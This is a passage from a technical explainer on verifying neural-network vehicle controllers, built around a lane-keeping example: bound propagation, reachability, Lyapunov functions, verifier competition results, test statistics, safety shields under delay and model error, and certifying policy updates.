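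$$x_{t+1}\le 0.4+0.8\,(1-\alpha)\,x_t.$$

With a slope of $\alpha=0$, the upper bound on the next offset is 1.2, which is too loose. With $\alpha=1$ it is 0.4, which is exact, and by symmetry the lower bound is $-0.4$, so splitting is unnecessary.

α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a group of mostly US universities, works this way. It adjusts the slopes of all units by gradient ascent until the bounds are as tight as it can make them. If they are still too loose, it uses *branch and bound*: it divides the problem into cases, for instance one in which a certain ReLU is active and one in which it isn't, and bounds each case separately. A network with 50 undecided units could in the worst case need $2^{50}$ cases.

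### Following the vehicle over time

The vehicle example needed only one step because the offset returned to the range it started in. Often there is no such range, and *reachability analysis* then computes the set of possible states step by step and checks that none of these sets contains an unsafe state. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of the tool CORA call this closed-loop verification and give the example of a car that must keep a safe distance over some period. Open-loop verification, by contrast, covers only the network's output.

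Looseness in the bounds accumulates over the steps. With plain intervals, the bound in the example doubles at each step and reaches 1,024 metres after ten steps, although the true offset by then is at most a tenth of a millimetre. Splitting the current range into four pieces at each step reduces the ten-step bound to 11 centimetres.

CORA instead uses *zonotopes*, sets that track how quantities depend on each other by describing each one with shared unknowns between $-1$ and 1. If the offset is $\varepsilon$ and the command is $-0.8\varepsilon$, the next offset is exactly $1.2\varepsilon-0.8\varepsilon=0.4\varepsilon$. At a ReLU that could be active or inactive, CORA adds a new unknown to cover the bend in the function, which makes the set somewhat too large. The tools NNV and nnenum use *star sets*, which can follow the bends exactly, though the set may then split into very many parts.

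The proof is easy to extend to disturbances. If wind can push the vehicle by up to 0.2 metres per step, the limits in the four-piece table grow from 0.8 to 1 metre, and the proof still holds. The real loop would tolerate pushes of 0.6 metres, so loose bounds also understate the controller's safety margin.

The result covers only the period the tool has computed. A proof for ten seconds of driving does not cover the eleventh second unless a later reachable set lies entirely inside an earlier one.

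### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* $V$ is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. For the example, $V(x)=x^2$ is one:

$$V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)=(0.4\,x_t)^2-x_t^2=-0.84\,x_t^2,$$

which is negative everywhere except at the target. The offset therefore shrinks towards zero from any starting point, with no time limit. Because $V$ never rises, a vehicle that starts within 1.8 metres also stays within 1.8 metres, so the same function proves both stability and a safety limit.

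For a neural controller with several state variables, engineers often train a second network to serve as $V$. They must then show that $V$ falls after one step from every state in a region, which reduces a statement about unlimited time to one about a single step. If another network represents the vehicle's dynamics, the three networks form one large network, and a tool that bounds a network's outputs can check the condition.

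The check is hardest near the target, where $V$ has little room to fall. In the example, take a piece from $a$ to $a+w$ on one side of the centreline. Interval bounds limit the next offset to $0.4a+1.2w$. This proves that $V$ falls only if the limit is below $a$, which requires $w$ to be less than half of $a$. The pieces must therefore get narrower towards the centreline. Twelve on each side are enough to cover offsets from 1 metre down to 1 centimetre, but no finite number reaches zero.

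The competition's benchmark for Lyapunov-stable controllers avoids this point by covering only rings, the states where $V$ lies between two positive values. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as a drone in two dimensions with a six-variable state. Its controller and Lyapunov function come from the method in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024). Certified training uses a verifier's bounds during training to make the finished network easier to verify. The benchmark models the drone's dynamics with a small ReLU network, so a proof applies to the real drone only if that network's error is also bounded.

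### Model checking

*Model checking* searches every possible run of a model with finitely many states. In the example, the four pieces can be the states. With exact arithmetic, an offset between 0.5 and 1 always leads to an offset between 0.2 and 0.4, so the outer piece leads to the inner piece. The inner piece leads only to itself. These four states and their four transitions are enough to show that the vehicle stays in the lane and ends up in the inner half of the range.

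The transitions must include everything that could happen from any point in a piece. If the modeller uses interval bounds instead, the outer piece leads to offsets between $-0.2$ and 0.8, a range that includes the outer piece itself. The search still proves that the vehicle never leaves, but it no longer proves that the vehicle reaches the inner half, because the model now contains a run that stays in the outer piece forever. Simulating only the midpoint of each piece would give a simpler model, but it would not prove either property because it could miss transitions from other points.

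*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) uses the model checker UPPAAL for traffic scenarios with other moving vehicles. For each state, an exhaustive search collects every action that still allows the car to avoid collisions and stay on the road. The result is certain within the model, and the search finds a safe way of driving if one exists. Checking a trained policy is a smaller task because the policy allows only one action per state.

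Exhaustive verification requires a coarse model and a short time span. In an earlier version of Gu's tool, the car could turn at only two speeds, one in each direction, and computing time grew exponentially with the length of the scenario. A finer choice of actions makes the model more realistic but the search longer. Exhaustive methods must also simplify systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, because whether such a system can reach a given state is undecidable in general.

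### What current tools can handle

In the 2026 competition, 13 tools worked on 3,373 problems in the main part, each with a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first, as in 2025. It decided 3,164 of them, or 94%, by proving the property or finding a counterexample. It ran on a rented cloud machine with one graphics card. Some of its results from Ladner and colleagues:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems decided | Average time limit |
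|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with Lyapunov function | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 27 s |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 | 90 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 116 s |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 | 15 min |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 100 s |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 100 s |
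| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 20 min |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but its problems allow only small changes to one image, in some cases to a single pixel. The control problems use tiny networks but cover large regions of states. Only α,β-CROWN and the runner-up, Vibecheck, proved anything about the 275-parameter drone network.

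Verifying small controllers has still become much faster. The collision-avoidance networks tell an aircraft which way to turn. When researchers first verified them, checking a property took anywhere from seconds to days, and some computations never finished. α,β-CROWN now typically takes about two seconds. Its developers say in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that a new way of discarding cases already proved can cut the running time for Lyapunov functions by more than half.

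The taxiing problem is closest to a lane-keeping car with a camera. Its designers put an image generator in front of the controller, so the combined network takes four inputs instead of thousands of pixels: the aircraft's offset, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the scene. The property to be verified is that the steering output stays close to a simple linear formula. The proof holds only for images that the generator can produce.

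None of this is a proof about a car in traffic. For many vehicle tasks, Krasowski considers it infeasible to verify a policy in advance for all admissible states, because that would require identifying every traffic situation that could arise. The alternative is to check individual actions as the car drives.

A verifier can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The count includes claimed violations without a valid counterexample, so not all of these are false proofs. Vibecheck had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems and α,β-CROWN for 123. ACT may be better there, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all problems with a known counterexample, so false proofs would probably have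 gone unnoticed. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding can also make verification tools give conflicting results. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 violations, while PyRAT reported 17 violations, so at least one property has both a claimed proof and a claimed counterexample. Neither tool received a penalty. The rules allow such a conflict if the counterexample misses the limit by no more than 0.0001, because computers that round differently can give different answers in such cases. An engineer can avoid this conflict by proving a slightly stricter limit than the one that matters, say 1.79 metres instead of 1.8.

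### What failure-free test runs mean

Testing needs no model of the network or the vehicle, only many runs. Suppose a controller fails in each run with probability $p$, independently of the other runs. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% limit:

$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the controller's failure rate is 26%, and after 300 it is 1%. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure. If one of 300 runs fails, the limit is about 1.6% instead of 1%.

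The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than one test in twenty would finish without a failure. It is not the probability that this controller's failure rate is below the limit, which also depends on how common good controllers were to begin with.

The calculation also assumes that the runs resemble real service and that the controller stays the same throughout. Three hundred drives on dry roads give no limit for drives on ice. A simulator that runs 1,000 drives a minute completes three million in 50 hours, but the resulting limit applies only to simulated drives.

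Testing many saved versions of a controller and choosing one that passes also weakens the result. A controller that fails in 1% of runs has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 test runs. If engineers test 20 versions with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. They should either choose the version first and test it on new runs, or set a stricter passing standard for each version.

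A tool that samples inputs can report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox, another competition entry, tests many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls such reports high-confidence but unsound. On a set of 21 problems about generated images of a car ahead, two of its answers were incorrect.

### When the real delay exceeds the modelled one

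The proofs for the example all assume that each command takes effect at the same offset from which it was computed. Gu's model contains a similar assumption. It has separate periods for sensing and for decisions, but at the end of each period, reading the sensors, choosing an action and starting it take no time.

Suppose commands in fact take effect one step late:

$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t-0.8\,x_{t-1}.$$

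A vehicle that starts 1 metre off centre with no command pending moves to 1.2, 0.64, $-0.19$ and $-0.74$ metres, and then settles. The loop is still stable, but the offset has exceeded 1 metre, which the proof had ruled out. $V=x^2$ rises from 1 to 1.44 in the first step, so it is no longer a Lyapunov function.

As in the previous section, the state has to include the pending command, which here depends only on the previous offset. A suitable function of both offsets is

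$$W_t=x_t^2-1.2\,x_t\,x_{t-1}+0.8\,x_{t-1}^2.$$

Substituting the equation for $x_{t+1}$ gives $W_{t+1}=0.8\,W_t$, so $W$ falls by 20% per step. $W_t$ is also always at least $0.55\,x_t^2$. A vehicle that starts within 1 metre with no command pending has $W\le1$, so its offset never exceeds $1/\sqrt{0.55}\approx1.35$ metres. This guarantees that the vehicle stays within the 1.8-metre limit, but not within the 1-metre limit.

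The same function also works when the delay varies between zero and one step. If a command arrives on time, $x_{t+1}=0.4\,x_t$ and $W_{t+1}=0.48\,x_t^2$, which is at most 87% of $W_t$. Since $W$ falls in both cases, the proof holds for any sequence of such delays.

With a constant delay of two steps, the offset goes from 1 to 1.2, 1.44, 0.93, 0.15, $-0.97$ and $-1.90$ metres. After six steps the vehicle is outside the 1.8-metre limit, and later swings are larger. The network is the same and the proof contains no mistake, but the proof's assumption about the delay no longer holds. The assumed delay must therefore be a true upper limit on the combined delay of the camera, computer and steering motor.

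Allowing for longer delays makes verification harder because the model must include the pending commands. A vehicle with six state variables, two commands per step and a delay of five steps needs a model with 16 variables, whereas the competition's Lyapunov and safety-certificate problems had at most six.

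## Can run-time safeguards protect a policy that keeps changing?

Each proof in the previous section covers one fixed network. If a fleet's learner changes the policy every few seconds, such a proof is out of date almost as soon as it is finished. A run-time safeguard instead checks each command before it reaches the motors, lets safe commands through and replaces unsafe ones. If it can handle any command, its protection doesn't depend on whether the policy came from fresh gradients, stale gradients or a training run that collapsed.

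### Building a shield

A *shield* is a safeguard that engineers compute in advance from a formal safety rule and a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the shield by solving a *safety game* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). One player chooses the vehicle's commands, the other chooses everything the vehicle cannot control, and the first player loses if the vehicle ever breaks the rule.

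The vehicle with the single offset $x$ can serve as an example. Its steering can now move it by at most 0.3 metres per step, and wind can push it by up to 0.1 metres:

$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad |u_t|\le 0.3,\quad |w_t|\le 0.1.$$

The offset must stay within 1.8 metres, but some offsets inside that limit are already unsafe. From 1.7 metres, the wind can push the vehicle to 1.84 metres even at full steering. The calculation therefore removes such offsets, then removes any from which the wind could force the vehicle into one already removed, and repeats this step. If the current limit is $L$, steering can guarantee that the vehicle stays within it for another step only from offsets up to $(L+0.2)/1.2$. Starting at 1.8, the limit falls to 1.67, 1.56 and 1.46, and approaches 1 metre, where full steering exactly cancels the growth in the offset and the worst wind.

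The offsets up to 1 metre form the *winning region*, from which the vehicle can stay safe for ever. A command is safe if it keeps the vehicle in this region whatever the wind does, so $1.2x+u$ must lie between $-0.9$ and $0.9$. At an offset of 0.9 metres, the vehicle must steer back by at least 0.18. If the policy proposes to go straight, the shield sends $-0.18$ instead.

A vehicle that starts in the winning region therefore never leaves it. The argument doesn't depend on the policy's parameter $k$, so no update can invalidate it. Suppose stale updates have left $k$ at 0.1, outside the stabilising set. Without a shield, the offset grows by 10% per step. With the shield and no wind, the vehicle drifts out to 0.9 metres and stays there, safe but off-centre, because the shield enforces a limit without making the policy stable.

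The shield's model needs to cover only what matters for safety. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The learner's task is to save energy, but the shield's model contains only the water level and the valve. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and water can flow in at 2 litres a second, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres. The game has 602 states, regardless of the size of the learner's network.

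The model also doesn't need probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proves that a shield against unsafe states is valid if its model includes every transition that can really occur. Extra transitions only make the shield more cautious.

### Backup controllers, barrier functions and online checks

In the *Simplex* design, which requires no game, engineers verify one simple backup controller and work out the region in which it keeps the vehicle safe. The learned policy drives as long as its next command is certain to keep the vehicle in that region. Otherwise, the backup takes over. A backup that can use the full steering range can protect the same region, within 1 metre of the centreline. A gentler backup that uses only half the range can guarantee safety only within 0.25 metres, so it has to take over much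 sooner.

A *control barrier function* $h$ is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The safeguard accepts a command if $h$ cannot fall too fast:

$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le1.$$

With $h=1-|x|$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the vehicle may use up at most half of its remaining margin per step. At 0.6 metres it has to steer back by at least 0.02, whereas the shield would let it steer outwards by up to 0.18. At each step, the safeguard finds the closest command that satisfies the inequality. This works for continuous commands without dividing the states into cells, but it requires a suitable $h$. The obvious choice for a 1.8-metre limit, $h=1.8-|x|$, fails because near the edge no available command satisfies the inequality.

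Traffic changes too much for a single precomputed safe region, so Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, repeat the safety check while the car drives. The policy's action produces an intended trajectory. A safety layer computes all the places other road users could occupy and, if necessary, changes the trajectory to the closest safe one.

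Wang and Althoff use *invariably safe sets*, states from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely, because a car that is safe only until the end of its planned trajectory could finish it just in front of a wall at full speed. In their survey, earlier safeguards for continuous commands guarantee safety for at most one time step or one planning horizon. They compared their method with a barrier function that Wang had designed earlier for motorways, and found reachability more suitable for long planning horizons. That comparison doesn't rule out better barrier functions. Their guarantee assumes that other road users obey the traffic rules, so it does not cover a driver who runs a red light.

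Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* adds a check on the model itself. Its method, Justified Speculative Control, uses a theorem prover to prove that a set of commands is safe and a second tool to derive two run-time tests from the proof. The controller monitor tests whether a command is in that set. The model monitor tests whether the vehicle just moved as the model predicted. In the example, a vehicle at 0.5 metres that steers back by 0.3 should end up between 0.2 and 0.4 metres, so the model is wrong if the vehicle ends up at 0.45.

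The policy can choose only verified commands as long as the model monitor passes. If the monitor fails, the policy can choose any command, because the proof that excluded some of them no longer applies. Fulton and Platzer prove safety only while the model holds. When the model no longer holds, they reward the learner for returning to situations the model describes. In preliminary simulations of adaptive cruise control, this reward reduced the number of unsafe states.

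### Shields for late observations

The shield in the example needs the vehicle's current offset. If its latest observation is several steps old, it can estimate the offset from the queued commands, but it must also allow for any wind since then. Without delay, the shield lets the vehicle go straight at offsets up to 0.75 metres. With delays of one, two and three steps, the limit applies to the estimated offset and falls to 0.65, 0.53 and 0.39 metres. With a delay of six steps or more, no shield exists, because the wind can push the vehicle farther during the delay than the steering can correct.

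In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) compute such shields for finite-state games. The shield stores the queue of pending commands. With three possible commands and a delay of three steps, treating every combination of state and queue as a separate state would make the game 27 times as large.

Their algorithm, which builds on work by Chen and colleagues, instead increases the delay one step at a time. Let $A_d(s;a_1,\dots,a_d)$ be the set of safe next commands if the last observed state is $s$ and the queue runs from the oldest command $a_1$ to the newest $a_d$. Then

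$$A_d(s;a_1,\dots,a_d)=\bigcap_{s'} A_{d-1}(s';a_2,\dots,a_d),$$

where $s'$ runs over all states that $a_1$ could lead to. A command is safe only if it is safe in every one of these cases. A state with no safe command at one delay cannot have one at a longer delay, so the algorithm discards it before continuing. The number of queues still grows exponentially, but this pruning keeps many of them out of the calculation.

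If the policy's command is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one. Because the car's exact position is uncertain, the shield selects the safe command that leaves the car the most steps away from an unsafe state, averaged over every state the car could be in. An alternative rule gives priority to states that would remain safe under longer delays. In tests, the two rules mostly selected the same command.

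Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in the driving simulator CARLA, with half-second steps and three commands: accelerate, brake and coast. At an intersection without traffic lights, the shield had to avoid a second car that could accelerate or brake at any time. The game tracked each car's distance to the crossing in steps of 2 metres and its speed in steps of 1 m/s, which gives about 1.1 million states. To be cautious, they had the model overestimate acceleration and underestimate braking power.

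At a crosswalk, pedestrians could move 1 metre in any direction per step. The rule forbade driving faster than 2 m/s within 5 metres of a pedestrian who was closer to the crosswalk than the car. With a three-step delay, a pedestrian could be 3 metres from the observed position.

In a third test, a robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it and the shield prevented collisions. The table shows the computation times for the two driving shields and the robot's average results over 2,000 steps. The intersection time without delay comes from Cano Córdoba's thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025).

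| Delay in steps | Crosswalk shield | Intersection shield | Robot's score | Corrections to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 s | 1.5 s | 42.5 | 91 |
| 1 | 9 s | 13 s | 34.3 | 108 |
| 2 | 34 s | 48 s | 31.5 | 114 |
| 3 | 119 s | 167 s | 26.8 | 122 |

These computing times do not slow the car's reactions, because the shield is computed before the car sets off. But after the first step of delay, each further step multiplies the computing time by about 3.5. A delay of 1.5 seconds is three steps in these tests, but 15 steps for a controller that makes ten decisions a second. At the same growth rate, the crosswalk shield would take more than twelve years to compute for a 15-step delay.

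Longer delays made the shields brake earlier in both driving tests. At the intersection, they also made the shield switch on and off repeatedly, because it guarded against the other car's worst-case behavior, which often didn't happen. No collision occurred there, and no car broke the crosswalk rule, but Cano Córdoba and colleagues do not report the number of runs. The tests used CARLA's standard driver, modified to be more reckless, rather than a policy that changed during training. The proof holds for any policy, but one damaged by stale updates might need far more corrections.

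### How safeguards fail

The most basic problem is a wrong model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield can fail only after the world does something the model excludes. Suppose the example vehicle is 0.9 metres off centre on ice, where its steering has only half the modelled effect. The policy proposes to go straight, and the shield corrects it at every step, as before. The vehicle still leaves its lane after nine steps, even without wind.

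A model monitor that tolerates 0.1 metres of disturbance from wind would detect the error on the second step, which is too late because steering at half strength can hold the vehicle only within 0.75 metres of the centreline. A monitor therefore needs a safety margin that is still sufficient after the model has failed.

*A delay longer than the assumed worst case* has a similar effect. A shield designed for no delay lets the vehicle go straight when its measured position is 0.75 metres off centre. If that measurement is two steps old and the vehicle has been going straight, it may already be 1.30 metres off centre, where the steering can no longer overcome the worst wind. A new policy network that runs more slowly can cause this failure if the shield waits for its command. The shield can prevent this by sending its own safe command whenever the policy misses a deadline.

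Outside the winning region, the vehicle may have no safe action left. Cano Córdoba notes that his shields' behaviour is undefined in situations that are unreachable in the model. Designers therefore have to add a fallback, such as full braking, but by definition they cannot prove that it will always work.

In the CARLA tests, discretisation errors occasionally led to states without a safe command, though no violation followed. A car at 1 m/s moves half a metre per half-second step. If a model with 2-metre cells rounded the car's position to the nearest cell at each step, the car would never move in the model. To be safe, the model has to include both the current and next cells as possible outcomes, which makes the shield more cautious. Smaller cells reduce this problem, but halving the cell size for both cars' positions and speeds makes the game 16 times as large.

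A policy can also come to rely on the shield's corrections. When the shield replaces an unsafe command, the training algorithm has to assign a reward to the original command. If it assigns the replacement's reward, it can reinforce the unsafe command. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider penalizing unsafe commands, but this does not guarantee that the policy will stop proposing them. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

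Carr and colleagues measured what happens when it doesn't. They trained policies on six simulated grid tasks and counted violations during 5,000 training episodes and in tests afterwards. In two of the settings, they switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes, either suddenly or gradually. The counts are averages over the six tasks:

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
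|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Gradually removing the shield teaches the policy to avoid most violations itself, but the guarantee is lost. If the shield stays on, the accident rate can be low even when the policy is unsafe.

An asynchronous learner needs accurate records of the shield's corrections. Suppose an old policy goes straight with probability 0.9 and steers right with probability 0.1, and the shield always replaces going straight with steering right. If the current policy steers right with probability 0.2, dividing this by the old policy's 0.1 gives an importance ratio of 2. The correct ratio is 1, because with the shield on, the car always steers right under both policies. The shield still keeps the car safe, but the learner trains on wrongly weighted data.

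### Robust shielding as a reply to model error

The shields described so far exclude every possible violation, which can make a car so cautious that it hardly moves. A probabilistic shield accepts a small risk, but limiting the risk of each command separately does not limit the total. Cano Córdoba gives an example, shown here with invented numbers. A shield accepts any command that preserves at least 95% of the best achievable chance of avoiding a collision. One command causes a collision with probability 5% and otherwise returns the car to the same state, where an almost perfectly safe command is also available. The shield accepts the risky command every time. If the policy chooses it 100 times in a row, the chance of avoiding a collision is 0.6%.

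*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem and also allows for errors in the model's probabilities. The method samples each command in each state many times, usually in a simulator, and computes an interval for the probability of every outcome. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within these intervals. To limit the total risk, it keeps a *violation budget*, which is how much probability of breaking the rule it may still allow for the rest of the run.

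Suppose the remaining budget is 1%. A command leads to a risky state with a probability between 5% and 10%, and otherwise to a state with no further danger. From the risky state, even the best policy breaks the rule with probability 8%. The worst-case risk is $0.10\times8\%=0.8\%$, so the shield accepts the command. With fewer samples, the interval might extend to 15%, which would raise the worst-case risk to 1.2%, and the shield would reject the command. Because the budget carries over from step to step, small risks cannot add up to more than the original limit.

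If the true probabilities lie within the learned intervals, every policy that follows the shield meets the limit, both during and after training. This guarantee holds even though the policy can change at any time and the model is only approximately known.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and command. The intervals were designed to contain all the true probabilities with 95% confidence. The robust shields met the required safety level in every case where they could be built. A shield that used the most likely probabilities without intervals often missed that level when there were few samples. But with too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could meet the required level. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the theorem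 is stronger evidence for safety than the measured rates.

The theorem's conditions are demanding for a fleet. The probabilities must not change, for instance with the weather, and the set of safety-relevant states must be finite. The shield must also observe the current safety-relevant state, so the method does not replace a delay-resilient shield.

The amount of data needed is also a problem. If the intersection game had random outcomes, three for each state and command, it would have about 10 million transitions. For 95% confidence in all the intervals together, each one could have only about a 5 in a billion chance of being wrong. An outcome that never occurred in 20,000 samples could still have a probability of up to 0.1% per step, which at two steps a second is as often as once every eight minutes. Collecting 20,000 samples for every state and command would take about 1,100 years of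 driving. Only a simulator could supply that many, so the guarantee would cover only simulated driving.

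## Does a proof of safety survive the next policy update?

A shield protects the vehicle whatever the policy proposes, but a proof about the policy itself covers only the weights used in the calculation. In the verification example, the network computed $u=-0.8x$, and interval bounds on four pieces proved that a vehicle within 1 metre of the centreline stays there. If the next update changes the gain from 0.8 to 2.5, those bounds no longer apply, and a vehicle 1 metre to one side of the centreline moves to 1.3 metres on the other side.

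Even a small update can invalidate a safety proof. Suppose a network scores "brake" at 2.01 and "accelerate" at 2.00 and picks the action with the higher score. If an update lowers the "brake" score by 0.02, the network accelerates instead. Engineers therefore have to verify each new version, reuse the old proof where it still applies, or work out in advance which changes would leave the proof valid.

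### Verifying every version

*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) certifies a controller after training, using a solver to check that its fixed weights satisfy a matrix inequality that implies stability. The guarantee doesn't depend on the optimiser, so a controller that passes is stable even if it was trained with stale gradients. If the controller fails, training can resume with a penalty for violating the inequality.

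*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) also uses verification failures in training. A verifier searches for states that violate the certificate, and the next round of training includes points close to them. This repeats until the verifier finds no more violations. ReachECO, the method in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), uses failed reachability checks to find the necessary corrections, builds them into the controller and verifies it again.

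A fleet that learns continuously can update its policy faster than a verifier can check it. α,β-CROWN typically needs about two seconds to check one property of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, and *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) counts ten such properties. Checking all ten in turn on one machine therefore takes about 20 seconds per version. A fleet that updates its policy every 2.5 seconds produces eight more versions in that time. If the cars download only verified versions, they are always between 8 and 16 updates behind the learner, so verification adds policy lag.

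### Reusing the old proof

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that verifies a network after its weights change by starting from the tree of cases that branch and bound produced for the old network. IVAN also removes splits that helped little the first time. In a small example, verifying the updated network from scratch took nine bounding calculations. Starting from the old tree reduced this to five, and removing those splits as well reduced it to three.

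Reusing the tree of cases from the earlier proof is sound because the cases still cover every input, whatever the weights are. The verifier recomputes the bound for each case and splits any case whose bound is too loose. A poor starting tree slows verification but can't produce a false proof.

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits. On average, IVAN was 3.8 times as fast as a verifier starting from scratch on collision-avoidance networks, and 2.4 times as fast on image classifiers. In the best case, verification time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

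They also changed every weight in five image classifiers at random. With changes of 2%, IVAN was between 1.3 and 2 times as fast as starting from scratch, but with changes of 10% it was slower on four of the five networks. Reuse therefore works best between neighbouring versions. A server that verifies only every eighth version has to reuse a proof across eight updates' worth of change. Ugare and colleagues did not test reinforcement-learning updates, so we don't know how quickly the benefit would disappear with those.

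Other forms of reuse are more limited. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speed-ups of up to 1.9 times, but only for related queries about one unchanged network. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* keeps the old proof's constraints on each layer and uses them to guide retraining. This makes the new network likely to keep the property, but the property still has to be verified for that network.

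### Certifying a region in advance

The verifier can also replace each weight with an interval. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) points out that the reachable set of such an interval network stays valid as long as the weights stay inside their intervals. Wider intervals allow larger updates but loosen the bounds, and the proof fails if the bounds become too loose.

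In the vehicle example, suppose the gain $k$ can be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.6, and consider the piece of road from 0.5 to 1 metre off centre. The command is then between $-1.6$ and $-0.2$, and $1.2x$ is between 0.6 and 1.2, so the next offset is between $-1$ and 1. The other three pieces also pass. This one calculation proves the property for every gain in the range, so updates that stay within it need no new proof.

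Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for the largest such region around a trained network. Let $\phi(\theta,x,y)$ measure the error of a network with parameters $\theta$ on an example $x$ with correct answer $y$. They solve

$$\max_T\ \text{size}(T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\theta'\in T}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(\theta',x_i,y_i)\le\delta.$$

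An exact solution is intractable if $T$ can have any shape. The method therefore restricts $T$ to simple shapes, mainly boxes, which set a lower and upper limit for each parameter. Interval bound propagation gives an upper bound on the worst error in the box, using up to four times as much computation as running the network normally. Gradient steps widen the box, while a Lagrange multiplier penalises it for exceeding the error limit. A final check certifies the box.

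Any training algorithm can then produce an update. If the new parameters lie outside $T$, *projection* replaces them with the nearest point inside. If $T$ is a box, projection clips each parameter to its limits. The guarantee holds for any algorithm and any new data, including data chosen to cause harm. To protect several tasks, the updated parameters have to stay in the intersection of their regions.

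The largest box isn't always the most useful, because the search tended to give wide intervals to weights that hardly affected the output and narrow ones to weights that mattered for the next task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search and choose among them later. Having some data from the next task also helps. In a digit-recognition test, using such data to choose which 82.5% of the weights to freeze raised accuracy on the next task from 20% to 73%.

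The error limit applies to a sample, so a guarantee for new inputs needs a margin. If the worst accuracy in the box is 95% on 1,000 independent examples, then with 95% confidence every network in the box has a true accuracy of at least 91%. This holds only if the examples were not used to choose the box.

In a timing test with two digit tasks, the whole procedure took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training. Computing the box took 13 of the 27 extra seconds. All these experiments used classifiers of digits, photographs or text, where a guarantee on average accuracy makes sense. Such a guarantee is not enough for a safety-critical controller, because a car that steers correctly in 91% of situations is not safe.

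### SafeAdapt

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning and requires safety in every listed state instead of on average. The method starts with a policy that is safe on one task and lets it learn another without losing safety on the first.

An engineer first supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. In the grid game Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, so moving into a hole is unsafe. A program then lists every state that has at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions in that state. The rule does not require transition probabilities or a record of which states the policy visits.

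At deployment the policy is greedy, meaning that it always takes its most probable action. SafeAdapt has to ensure that this action is safe, but "most probable" can jump from one action to another, which makes it unsuitable for gradient methods. The method therefore uses the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has $m$ safe actions, the greedy action is certainly safe when

$$\sum_{a\ \text{safe}}\pi(a|s)>\frac{m}{m+1}.$$

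Suppose three of four actions are safe and their probabilities add up to more than 3/4. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/4, while the unsafe action has less than 1/4, so the greedy (most probable) action is safe. Below the threshold, the test is inconclusive. For example, if two safe actions have probabilities of 38% and 23% and an unsafe one has 39%, the safe total is 61%, but the greedy action is unsafe.

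SafeAdapt then finds a box around the original parameters $\theta_0$, with half-width $\alpha_i$ for parameter $i$. It maximises $\sum_i\log\alpha_i$, the logarithm of the box's volume up to a constant, while interval bounds keep the safe total above the threshold in every listed state. During training on the new task, each update ends with

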